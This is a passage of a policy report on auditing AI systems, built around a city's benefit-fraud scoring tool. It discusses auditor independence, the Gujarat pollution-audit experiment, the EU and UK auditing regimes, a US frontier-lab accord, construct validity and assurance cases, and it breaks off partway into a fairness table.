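Independence gets the most attention because an auditor who lacks it can undermine the other principles without anyone noticing. ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the IESBA code both name four main threats to it. The most obvious is self-interest, where the auditor gains from a good verdict, usually through next year's contract. Self-review arises when auditors check their own work, as when a firm that helped a software company design its bias tests is later asked whether those tests are adequate. Familiarity grows over years of working with the same people, until the auditor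 stops asking for proof. Intimidation includes threats to sue, to change auditors or to withhold data. The IESBA code adds a fifth threat, advocacy, which arises when an auditor has argued the client's case in public or in court.

Some safeguards are flat bans. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits a certifier from advising a client on the management system it certifies, and requires someone other than the auditor to decide whether to grant the certificate. For listed companies and similar clients, the IESBA code limits the lead audit partner to seven years, followed by five years away. If one such client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, the firm needs extra safeguards, and if this continues for five years, it normally has to resign. A small AI audit firm with three customers paying similar fees would exceed 15% with each of them. The limit doesn't apply to most AI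 audits, but firms in a young industry find independence difficult because each customer supplies so much of their income.

### Whether payment by the auditee corrupts the result

Certifiers earn their income from the organisations they certify. ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes this as a potential threat to impartiality, but allows it and requires certifiers to manage the threat. The best evidence on whether they can comes from factories in western India.

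In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the experiment hired and paid private firms to audit them. An audit team visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

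The regulator, the auditors and the plants already agreed that the system's audit reports were unreliable when Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which for most of them was less than the cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

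The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to re-check a sample of readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a re-check was 20%.
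4. From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the re-checks showed them to be.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Re-checks found that 29% of their audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. Under the new arrangement, a false pass was 80% less likely, a fall of 23 percentage points. Plants under that arrangement also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

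Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. Better people taking the better-paid jobs therefore can't explain the improvement. Many auditors in Gujarat managed to stay impartial when the incentives changed, although Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that this is impossible once auditors are deeply involved in a client's interests.

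The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because it made all four changes at once. It shows that auditors often report falsely when the client chooses them, the client pays them and nobody re-checks their work. A study of credit ratings that Duflo and colleagues cite addresses payment more directly. It compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

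### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs from factory chimneys in several ways that matter.

A second inspector in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same spot and compare the two readings. Some AI tests are even easier to repeat. A plant's production may change between inspections, but if the city keeps a copy of the model and the test claims, another firm can run the same test a month later. If the criterion is that "investigators exercise meaningful judgement", however, two honest auditors may disagree, so a mismatch wouldn't show that either had lied. Re-checks are therefore much more useful for measured criteria, such as the rate of wrongful flags.

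Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Gujarat's audits followed a standard format, so any certified team could audit any plant in its class, but a firm that is good at testing face recognition may be useless at testing systems that detect benefit fraud. Gujarat also had a regulator that fined or closed plants. No authority is yet prepared to punish the city's supplier for a high false positive rate, so better reports to the council might not change anything.

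Still, the experiment is strong evidence that safeguards can fail when they leave the client in charge. The ordinary plants in Gujarat had qualified auditors, a limit on how long an audit firm could keep the same client, and severe penalties on paper, yet more than a quarter of their audits were false passes. Anyone who proposes qualifications or rotation as the whole remedy for AI audits should explain why they would work better than they did in Gujarat.

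### Other ways to appoint and pay an auditor

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an auditor's independence from the auditee from 0 to 3. A team that reviews its own work gets 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation that the auditee pays gets 2, and the paper places most third-party audits of algorithms today at this grade. For grade 3, someone other than the auditee must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have enforceable rights of access.

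Pooled funding is one way to reach the top grade. Providers or deployers pay a levy into a pool that pays the auditors, so no auditor's income depends on pleasing one company. The weak point is that the pool's managers may set auditors' fees too low. Auditors will then do less careful work, as Gujarat's did when plants bargained their fees down.

When a regulator assigns the auditor, the client cannot shop around for a lenient firm. Choosing purely at random would be unwise for AI while firms' expertise is so uneven, but a regulator could shortlist firms that know the kind of system being audited and choose among them at random. New York City's law on hiring software requires an independent auditor but lets the employer choose one.

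Cooling-off periods require an auditor to leave after some years, or a person to wait before moving between a client and its auditor. They work well against familiarity between auditor and client, but do little about self-interest, since an auditor in the first year of a three-year term still wants to be kept on for the other two. They also cost more for AI, because each new auditor must learn a complicated system. When the United States reformed company audits in 2002, three former heads of its securities regulator supported compulsory rotation, but the reform did not include it.

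Disclosure is the easiest option. The auditor states in the audit report who chose it, who paid and what else it sells to the auditee. Readers can then discount the verdict, although they won't know by how much, and disclosure doesn't make the measurements any more accurate. It is worth requiring because it adds only a few lines of text.

The city can act before there is a national scheme. The council, rather than the benefits office or the software company, could pick the audit firm from a shortlist and pay it a fixed fee from the council's own budget. The contract could bar the firm from selling advice to the software company for two years and state that a second firm will re-run a fifth of the tests. This would be expensive for a small city, but several cities that use the same software could share the bill.

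### Auditors inside and outside the organisation

Internal auditors know about problems that an outside firm may never learn to ask about. They can read the code, see which tests failed, sit in on design meetings and object before the system goes live, when changes are easier to make. But their employer sets their salaries and usually decides whether anyone else reads their findings, so claimants have little reason to rely on a favourable report from them. The public may put more trust in an outside auditor's report, provided that the contract allows publication. However, an outside auditor sees mostly what the auditee chooses to show, and may take weeks to learn what an internal auditor could explain in one conversation.

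An organisation with a risky system needs both internal and external auditors. Internal auditors catch problems early, and external auditors check whether the internal work can be trusted. Some audits combine the roles. In an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics, the auditors came from outside but worked with the company to get information. They examined only one product because they couldn't get access to the others.

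*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look at how an AI system fits together with its other components and its surroundings. Nearly 75% of the audits took an internal approach, and most lacked an external, independent auditor. Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of the audits, and over half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor was. The review compares this with aerospace, where external auditors need specified training and work to a common standard. Fewer than 5% of the AI documents referred to an established standard or certification.

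These figures cover only one kind of AI audit, as described in documents that the researchers found in a late-2024 search. About two-thirds of the documents propose or describe a method but report no audit that used it. The review does show that people who design such audits seldom include an outside auditor. Davis and colleagues suggest that one practical reason is that insiders already have the access the work requires.

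The EU's AI Act also relies on insiders more than its reputation suggests. Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, providers assess themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in the annex, including social benefits. The provider checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act and signs a declaration, and no outside body has to review the system before it goes on sale. If the city were in the EU, the software company itself would therefore carry out the first check the Act requires.

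Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, to the full set of requirements. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. The standards are late, and if they are still missing when the duties begin in December 2027, these providers will need an outside assessment that they might otherwise have avoided. AI inside a regulated product, such as a lift, goes through that product's existing procedure, which may involve a notified body.

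Notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess and may not advise them, but the provider normally chooses the body and pays its fee. National authorities supervise these bodies and can withdraw their status, a power similar to the one Gujarat's regulator had. This power is a safeguard if the authorities use it.

### When a model does the auditing

Auditors increasingly use AI for part of their work, which creates a conflict of interest that involves no money. Suppose the city adds a language model that summarises claimants' letters for investigators. The auditor has 40,000 summaries to check and uses another language model to compare them with the letters. If both models come from the same family, they may misread the same letters in the same way, and the auditor will mistake their agreement for accuracy.

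Ghanem and Al-Bander put this into a formula. Let *p* be the share of faults that each model misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they coincide. The share of faults that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two models each miss 10% of faults, both will miss only 1% of faults when their misses are unrelated, but the second model adds nothing if it misses the same 10% as the first.

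Real cases fall between these extremes. The paper cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, about 5% of faults would get past both models in the example above, and even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two and a half independent ones. The problem predates language models. In a classic software engineering experiment, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together far more often than expected by chance.

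The figure for judges is only a rough guide, since those models were rating text, not auditing. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal team using a model from the auditee's family would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This number is not a measurement, because it depends on values they assumed, including a 60% chance that the team reports what it finds, but the direction of the argument is sound without it.

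The auditor should use a model from a different family and vendor than the one being audited and, where possible, a rule-based check or a human reader for the points on which the verdict depends. If a company won't disclose which model its product is built on, the auditor should not assume that it differs from the auditor's own. A named person with authority to withhold the audit opinion should sign it. For the letters, the auditor could have staff read a random few hundred without seeing either model's output. The city's original scoring system is less of a problem, because a model that gives a score to a human decision-maker needs only a conventional audit.

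Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade the independence of the auditor, the auditing model and the evidence separately, then give the audit the lowest of the three grades. An audit would get 0 if a regulator appointed the auditor but the auditor used the auditee's own model to assess the auditee's own account of events. This rule is useful because it prevents an auditor's official standing from hiding a lack of independence elsewhere. The three separate grades are more informative than the minimum, though, and Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a 2 on one scale needn't mean the same as a 2 on another.

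### Britain's plan for a profession

British buyers of AI assurance have many sellers to choose from but few ways to judge their quality. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted over 524 companies in the market, with an estimated 12,500 employees, and described the quality of what they sell as unclear. It cited a report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

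The government considered three remedies. It could support certificates or a register for individual auditors, which it calls professionalisation. It could certify particular processes, such as a method for testing bias. Or it could have audit firms accredited. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Certifying a process takes time and money. A comparable scheme in cybersecurity took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A certificate would also fix a method in place while good practice is still changing, and could make people think there is a consensus when there isn't. There were too few standards to accredit firms against, and their services were too varied.

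These are good reasons. Approving a bad test too early could do more damage than approving none, because people would stop checking. The focus on people also fits the government's research with the Alan Turing Institute, which found that auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Audit firms were training their own staff because they couldn't find suitable courses, and newcomers had no clear route into the job.

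But professionalisation mainly addresses incompetence. The roadmap lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the four barriers to a trusted market, but not who chooses and pays the auditor. If companies hired their own auditors from a register, the incentives in the city would be roughly the same as they were in Gujarat, even if every auditor on the register were excellent.

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to draft the voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills auditors need. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, which has an initial term of one year. The other founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI. The trade association techUK heads an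 industry advisory group.

The membership has plenty of expertise and some commercial interests. BSI already sells an algorithm auditing service, and techUK's members include technology companies that auditors would examine. A workable code would be hard to write without such people, but it will be more credible if it includes rules that limit their commercial interests. Two obvious candidates are a ban on auditing systems that the auditor's own firm helped design, and a duty to disclose all income from the auditee. Because the code is voluntary, auditors who break it may face no penalty until there is a register they can be struck off. The roadmap suggests that auditing could be the first specialism to have one.

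### The White House accord

The American plan relies first on companies to oversee their own models. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of six AI companies signed a two-page voluntary accord with President Trump, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord describes four layers of control for the most capable models. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

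The deadlines were announced in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish.

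The companies have to choose their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards are due, and they will write those standards themselves. An auditor who arrives in December may have no standards to audit against, and in February may have standards that the company wrote with the audit in mind.

The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define the qualifications or independence an assessor needs and has no rule for conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise with a thorough examination, and another with a narrow check by a firm that helped design its controls. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if the rules required accreditation. This is a reason for caution about the proposed remedy, which includes minimum qualifications and, where appropriate,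 accreditation. The complaint is still correct, because a reader who doesn't know how a company chose its auditor can't tell how far to trust the verdict.

Desai also argues that neither a background in testing models nor one in professional auditing qualifies a person to assess everything, a point that applies well beyond the accord. Testers understand how models behave and how someone might attack them, while auditors understand controls and evidence. A sensible audit team for a company that builds frontier models would include both and would state in its report who judged what.

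Even with those gaps, the third layer is better than letting companies answer only to themselves, and the signatories could improve it with little effort. They could publish each auditor's name, fee and other business with the company, and state which systems the audit leaves out. Under the accord's own structure, the board committee could choose the auditor instead of the safety team's managers, who are among the people being audited. The company would still be paying for its own audit.

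### Who checks the auditors

A body that oversees auditors might help with several of these problems. The United States has had one for company audits since 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after a series of accounting scandals, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates those firms and can fine them. Desai wants independent quality review of AI assessments, and a British register of auditors would need somebody to run it.

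Such a body could help because customers can't judge an audit by reading it. A careless report may look like a careful one, so the cheaper firm wins the contract. In Gujarat, this drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work. The regulator then largely ignored reports it didn't believe, which gave auditors even less reason to write honest ones. The body could break this cycle by re-running a sample of tests, and honest firms would have good reason to want it.

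An oversight body faces two serious objections. The first is that it enforces standards, and for AI many of the standards don't exist yet. It might end up checking paperwork because that is what it knows how to do. It could also make registration so expensive that only the largest accounting firms could afford it. The second objection is that oversight alone leaves the auditor's incentives mostly unchanged. Eleven years after Sarbanes-Oxley, American companies still paid their own auditors, and Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

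Public bodies can lack independence too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's centre for AI standards and safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. An overseer that answers to politicians may go easy on companies they favour or be hard on those they dislike. Companies will also lobby their overseer whether or not it answers to politicians.

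A small body with a narrow job would avoid much of this. It could keep a public register of auditors, require them to file their reports and conflicts of interest, and re-run a random sample of their repeatable tests. A levy on all registered firms and their clients could fund it, and its directors could serve fixed terms so that no minister could dismiss one over an unwelcome result. It should not approve AI systems itself, because it would then be reviewing its own work whenever it checked an audit of a system it had approved. It could wait to judge whether auditors assessed "meaningful human oversight" correctly until there are criteria precise enough for two auditors to agree on.

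## Turning a principle into a test

The council has picked an audit firm and given it a list of principles that includes "safety" and "respect for privacy". The firm can't test either of them until someone decides what would count as a failure, and much of the ethical judgement in an audit goes into that decision.

### From a word to a criterion

Take privacy, and the language model that summarises claimants' letters for investigators. Suppose the software company trained this model partly on old letters to the city, which mention illnesses, debts and violent husbands. The city and its auditor could reach a criterion in five steps:

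1. Name the harm and who bears it. The model might copy a detail from an old letter into the summary of somebody else's. The victim is a former claimant, who will probably never find out.
2. Define the concept. Privacy also covers how long the city keeps letters and who can open them, but those need criteria of their own. Here it means that no summary reveals a personal detail from another claimant's letter.
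3. Choose something observable. Reviewers compare each summary with its letter and mark any name, address or diagnosis that the letter doesn't contain. They then search the old letters for it, since the model may simply have made it up.
4. Set a threshold before anyone runs the test. The city might require that reviewers confirm no disclosures in 5,000 summaries.
5. Decide what would count against the system. One confirmed disclosure fails it. If the company won't hand over the old letters, reviewers can't confirm anything, and the result is "not tested" rather than a pass.

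The threshold has to be set before the test because people will be tempted to move it afterwards. If reviewers find three disclosures, the company will call three in 5,000 an excellent result, and the city, which has already paid for the software, will want to agree.

The third step involves more choices than it seems to. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) discuss models that repeat their training data, and ask how much text has to match before it counts as repetition. Is it 30 tokens (words or fragments of words), or 50? Does a translation count? Each answer changes what the result means. Either length would be a bad choice for the city, because "HIV positive, staying with her sister at 14 Mill Lane" is much shorter than 30 tokens and is exactly what a former claimant would want kept private.

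The same steps apply to "safety". The main harm is that an honest household goes without money while an investigator checks its claim, since the benefit system can't injure anyone directly. The city could measure the share of honest claims on which it stops payment for more than seven days, and set a limit on that share. It could also decide that any eviction during such a wait counts against the system, even if the share is within the limit.

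### Whether the measure captures the idea

Two of the same researchers, Jacobs and Wallach, had earlier brought the underlying problem to computer scientists' attention in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). They distinguish a construct, an idea that nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the observable thing that stands in for it. "Teacher effectiveness" is a construct, and pupils' test scores are one way to operationalise it. They argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair software come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

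The easier check is for reliability, which means that the measure gives the same answer when nothing has changed. One model that scored teachers gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach also cite Britain's Universal Credit, which measured income over a rolling month that began when a person claimed. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. The developers could have caught this by checking whether a claimant's measured income depended on the start date. The city's auditor should run the same check on any income figure used in the score.

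Construct validity is how well a measure captures the idea it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table applies them to the city's safety measure, which uses days without payment as a proxy for hardship.

| Aspect | What it asks | For the city |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A 40-day wait should usually be worse than a two-day one |
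| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | Days without payment leave out debt and fear |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same idea? | Compare it with welfare advisers' ratings of the same cases |
| Discriminant validity | Is it picking up a different idea? | Families with and without savings get the same figure, so it may reflect office delays more than hardship |
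| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | Longer waits should go with more rent arrears |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know about the idea? | If hardship makes people give up valid claims, longer waits should bring more withdrawals |
| Consequential validity | What happens because people use the measure? | Staff may release a payment on day seven and stop it again on day eight |

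Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. An auditor with a small budget won't run all seven checks but can report which ones they ran.

Wallach and colleagues argue that generative AI makes measurement harder because people want to measure more abstract things about it. They borrow a four-level scheme from political science: the broad idea, an explicit definition, the instruments and the measurements. Their example is text that demeans social groups. The definition specifies particular groups and patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The instruments include trained reviewers with a written guide, and the measurements are their counts.

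*Position* argues that AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea to the instruments for measuring it. Two popular tests for stereotyping relied on crowdworkers to apply a loose definition, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Nobody can be sure what the resulting scores measure. Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model doesn't solve this. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's aspects to examine models that act as judges.

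### When cost stood in for need

The best-known failure of this kind comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one widely used product's inputs, its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital, and those patients' later health records.

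The programme was meant for the people who needed care most, but the software predicted whose care would cost the most. That seems reasonable, since sick people usually cost more. The software didn't use race, and its cost predictions were similarly accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' illnesses. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. A score that predicted cost accurately therefore understated Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients. In a simulation that removed the gap in health,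 the Black share of patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An honest auditor who tested whether the system predicted cost equally well for both groups would have passed it. Human review didn't fix the problem. Doctors helped decide who joined, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

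Changing the prediction target helped far more. When the researchers trained one model to predict cost and another to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 14.1% of the first model's highest-risk group and 26.7% of the second's. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These results come from stored data and don't show that any patient received better care.

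*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reused the case to test a method for spotting a biased target. The method identified the least biased of three targets using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, which is encouraging for auditors who get little data. But it can compare only recorded outcomes. The city's system learned from what past investigators found, so its records don't show which uninvestigated claims were faulty. To learn how well investigators' findings match the actual errors in claims, the city will have to investigate a few hundred claims chosen at random.

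### The assurance case

An assurance case organises the auditor's criteria, test results and assumptions into an argument that the evidence supports a particular claim. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) builds one for a digital replica of British airspace. It sets out a top-level claim, the narrower claims that support it and the evidence for each, and states assumptions and justifications explicitly. *E-LENS* (2025) adapts the idea to ethics and requires specific evidence that the system satisfies the principles relevant to the setting where it operates.

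A short case for the letter summariser might read:

- Claim: when city investigators use version 3 of the summariser on typed letters in English, it doesn't reveal one claimant's personal details in another's summary.
- Argument: a detail could leak because the model memorised an old letter or because the case system gave it the wrong file. If the evidence rules out both, the claim holds.
- Evidence on memorising: reviewers confirmed no disclosures in 5,000 summaries. The auditor also gave the model the opening lines of 2,000 old letters, and it continued none of them with real details.
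- Evidence on wrong files: three months of logs show that each request drew on one claimant's file.
- Assumption: the company handed over every letter it used in training.
- Expiry: the city repeats the tests if the company changes the model or if staff start to scan handwritten letters.

The claim is deliberately narrow. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top-level claim specify the model version, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk, and that the case list which changes call for a new check. It also warns against adding up pieces of evidence without checking whether they depend on each other. Here, both tests for memorising rely on the company's set of old letters. If that set is incomplete, both could miss the same leak, so the second test adds less evidence than it appears to.

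The city could instead claim that the summariser leaks no more often than the clerks who used to write summaries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparison with a baseline among the usual types of claim. Such claims are often easier to support, and sometimes fairer, because the clerks weren't expected to be perfect. But the city would have to measure how often the clerks leaked, and if they were careless, a poor system would look acceptable.

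The quality of an assurance case depends on how willing its author is to look for problems, and the author is often the company that wants approval. One remedy is to have someone write a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents three counter-cases to a developer's safety argument. It also argues that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-stakes decision to deploy a model whose inner workings are opaque. A counter-case for the summariser could start with paraphrase. If the model turns "HIV positive" into "a long-term blood infection", a search of the old letters for the same words will miss it.

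### Criteria off the shelf

All this takes time, so auditors would like criteria they can reuse. Kim and colleagues designed an assurance process to supply them, and tried it on a document-tagging tool and a housing tool. It consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a grading grid and a report template. The grid covers every stage from deciding whether to use AI to monitoring it in use. Assessors use it to grade the process and the outcome separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The system then gets one of four overall grades. The lowest means that the assessors had too little access to judge, which is useful because a company can't pass by refusing access.

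Two of the researchers interviewed four people who had worked on the tagging tool and seven involved with the housing tool, and found problems with both. Someone at the private firm said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for", and the tagging tool never went into use. A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people further down the line but had no way to find out.

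Six specialists in assurance, auditing or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation and mostly approved, with reservations. One found the process too high-level, and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. Three warned that errors could arise, partly because assessors differ in skill and judgement. One told Kim and colleagues that they couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. In the pilots, some staff without a technical background struggled with the questions.

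This is weak evidence that the process works. The specialists judged a presentation and hadn't used the process, and the researchers found them through their own contacts and industry groups. The pilots collected no data, performance results or documentation from the two systems, so they barely tested the half of the grid that grades outcomes. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance. Some grades depend on phrases such as "some room for improvement", which two honest assessors could easily interpret differently. The pilots do suggest that structured interviews can uncover bad management.

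Governments and international bodies also publish ready-made tools. The UK government states that 38% of these tools include possibly harmful measures. That figure comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, but the report supports only a much weaker claim.

Kaye and Dixon looked at more than 30 items and found 18 that met their definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of the 18 (38.9%) "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule, all of which researchers have criticised. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The four-fifths rule is an American rule of thumb that compares how often different groups are selected, with 80% as the cut-off.

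A tool counted even if it only mentioned a disputed method. Chile's standard terms for buying AI counted because they mention that LIME could be used for explanations. An American federal framework counted because it names, as an example of guidance, a software package that includes a measure based on the four-fifths rule. Singapore's AI Verify, by contrast, runs SHAP. Another document from Singapore warns that SHAP and LIME may introduce bias. The OECD's whole catalogue counted as one tool, although 15 of its entries feature the disputed methods.

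The figure therefore doesn't show that 38% of the tools on the market are faulty, or that any of the seven harmed anyone. Kaye and Dixon chose tools published mainly by governments and international bodies, and with only 18 in the sample, counting one more or one fewer changes the figure by more than five percentage points. Press reports also left out some of these qualifications. IAPP's *The well intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reported that more than a third of the tools "had critical flaws".

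The worry behind the number is still valid, because a threshold taken from one setting may make no sense in another. A rule of thumb about American hiring gives no reason to think 80% is the right cut-off for stopping benefit payments in a British city. Kaye's later work on tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore, *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (2025), concludes that some shortcomings appear only when people use a tool in its real setting. An auditor who borrows a criterion should first test it on a few of the city's own cases.

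### Whether to measure ethics at all

Some people think the whole exercise is a mistake, and they have a point.

Principles are very hard to enforce without measurement. If a city promises only to "respect claimants' dignity", or a company says it "believes in responsible AI", it is hard to show that either has broken its word. Nandi (2025), in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*, attributes the gap between principle and practice partly to unenforceable principles and a lack of standards and compliance mechanisms. Audits help close this gap by checking how far the principles can be observed in what organisations do.

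Sceptics reply that measurement drops whatever is hard to count. A report may record the days someone went without payment but omit the humiliation of explaining a divorce to a fraud investigator. People can also game the measures. If the criterion is that an official reviews every flag, officials can meet it by clicking "reviewed" after four seconds. Kim and colleagues worry about organisations that adopt assurance for show. Jacobs and Wallach object that when people settle a dispute over values inside a formula, those whom the system affects most find it harder to take part. Even people who favour measurement admit how little they know about doing it. In Tech Policy Press' *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, a speaker on the development of NIST's risk framework calls many questions about how to measure AI "still unsolved research".

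The sceptics are right about bad metrics, but that doesn't justify leaving principles vague. A criterion needs evidence, but the evidence needn't be a number. Anyone can check the criterion "The letter that stops a payment gives the reason and explains how to appeal" by reading the letter. To assess humiliation, the auditor could interview 30 claimants whom the city investigated and found honest, and report what they said without turning it into a score. The city can also easily game an unmeasured principle by announcing that it complies.

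Gaming is a serious problem wherever the verdict depends on a number. Pairing measures that pull against each other, such as wrongly stopped payments and overpayments that the city missed, helps the auditor notice when staff improve one by neglecting the other. The auditor can also keep the test cases secret and watch a few reviews in person. These steps won't stop a determined cheat, but they make honest work take less effort relative to cheating.

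### Who sets the threshold, and who should be asked

Where the law sets no limit, the elected council should choose one, in public and before the test. The software company and the auditor both have a conflict of interest, but the company can still tell the council what a stricter limit would involve, and the auditor can tell it whether the planned test could detect a breach.

Councillors will choose a limit better if they see how many people it affects. Suppose the city handles 40,000 honest claims a year. A limit of 1% on wrongly stopped payments allows 400 households to go without money for more than a week, and a limit of 0.5% allows 200. To meet the stricter limit, the city might have to open fewer investigations and miss some overpayments. The choice affects taxpayers as well as claimants, which is a reason to leave it to a body that answers to both.

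Claimants are most useful earlier, when the city is deciding what counts as harm. Wallach and colleagues favour writing the definition separately from the instruments so that people who can't read code can argue about it. In their example, disabled people might point out that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling someone "inspirational", which a team of engineers could easily miss. A claimant might tell the city that seven days is the wrong period, because a payment that arrives two days after the rent is due can mean a penalty. Claimants can help again once there are results, by saying whether the results match what happened to them.

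To consult people, the city would have to pay them for their time, provide interpreters and perhaps childcare, and allow several weeks. Reviewers who read distressing letters need support, and *Position* warns that heavy training and too many trial runs can burn them out. People may still feel excluded if the city consults them only after it has fixed the definition. Those who come to a meeting may also differ from those who don't, especially if the people who stay away are afraid of the benefits office. Wallach and colleagues accept that an evaluator can use their method without consulting anyone, but think this is probably unwise when the stakes are high.

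The wording of the city's questions matters too. A user of the housing tool told Kim and colleagues that people in need of housing might not understand the interview questions, and the pilots included no interviews with them. Questions about "problem formulation" will get few useful answers from a family that has just lost a week's money. The city would do better to ask what happened when the payment stopped, what the family did about it, and what would have helped.

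## Testing for fairness

The council's limit on wrongly stopped payments applies to claimants as a whole, so the city could meet it while one group suffered nearly all the errors. The auditor therefore also has to compare groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria for doing this, and some of the most popular can't all be satisfied at once.

### The main measures

Suppose the auditor compares two groups of 1,000 claimants. The base rate, the share of claims that contain an error, is 20% in Group A and 10% in Group B. In both groups, the system catches 80% of the faulty claims, and half of the claims it flags are faulty. "Innocent" claimants are those whose claims contain no error.

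| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims flagged (true positives, TP) | 160 | 80 |
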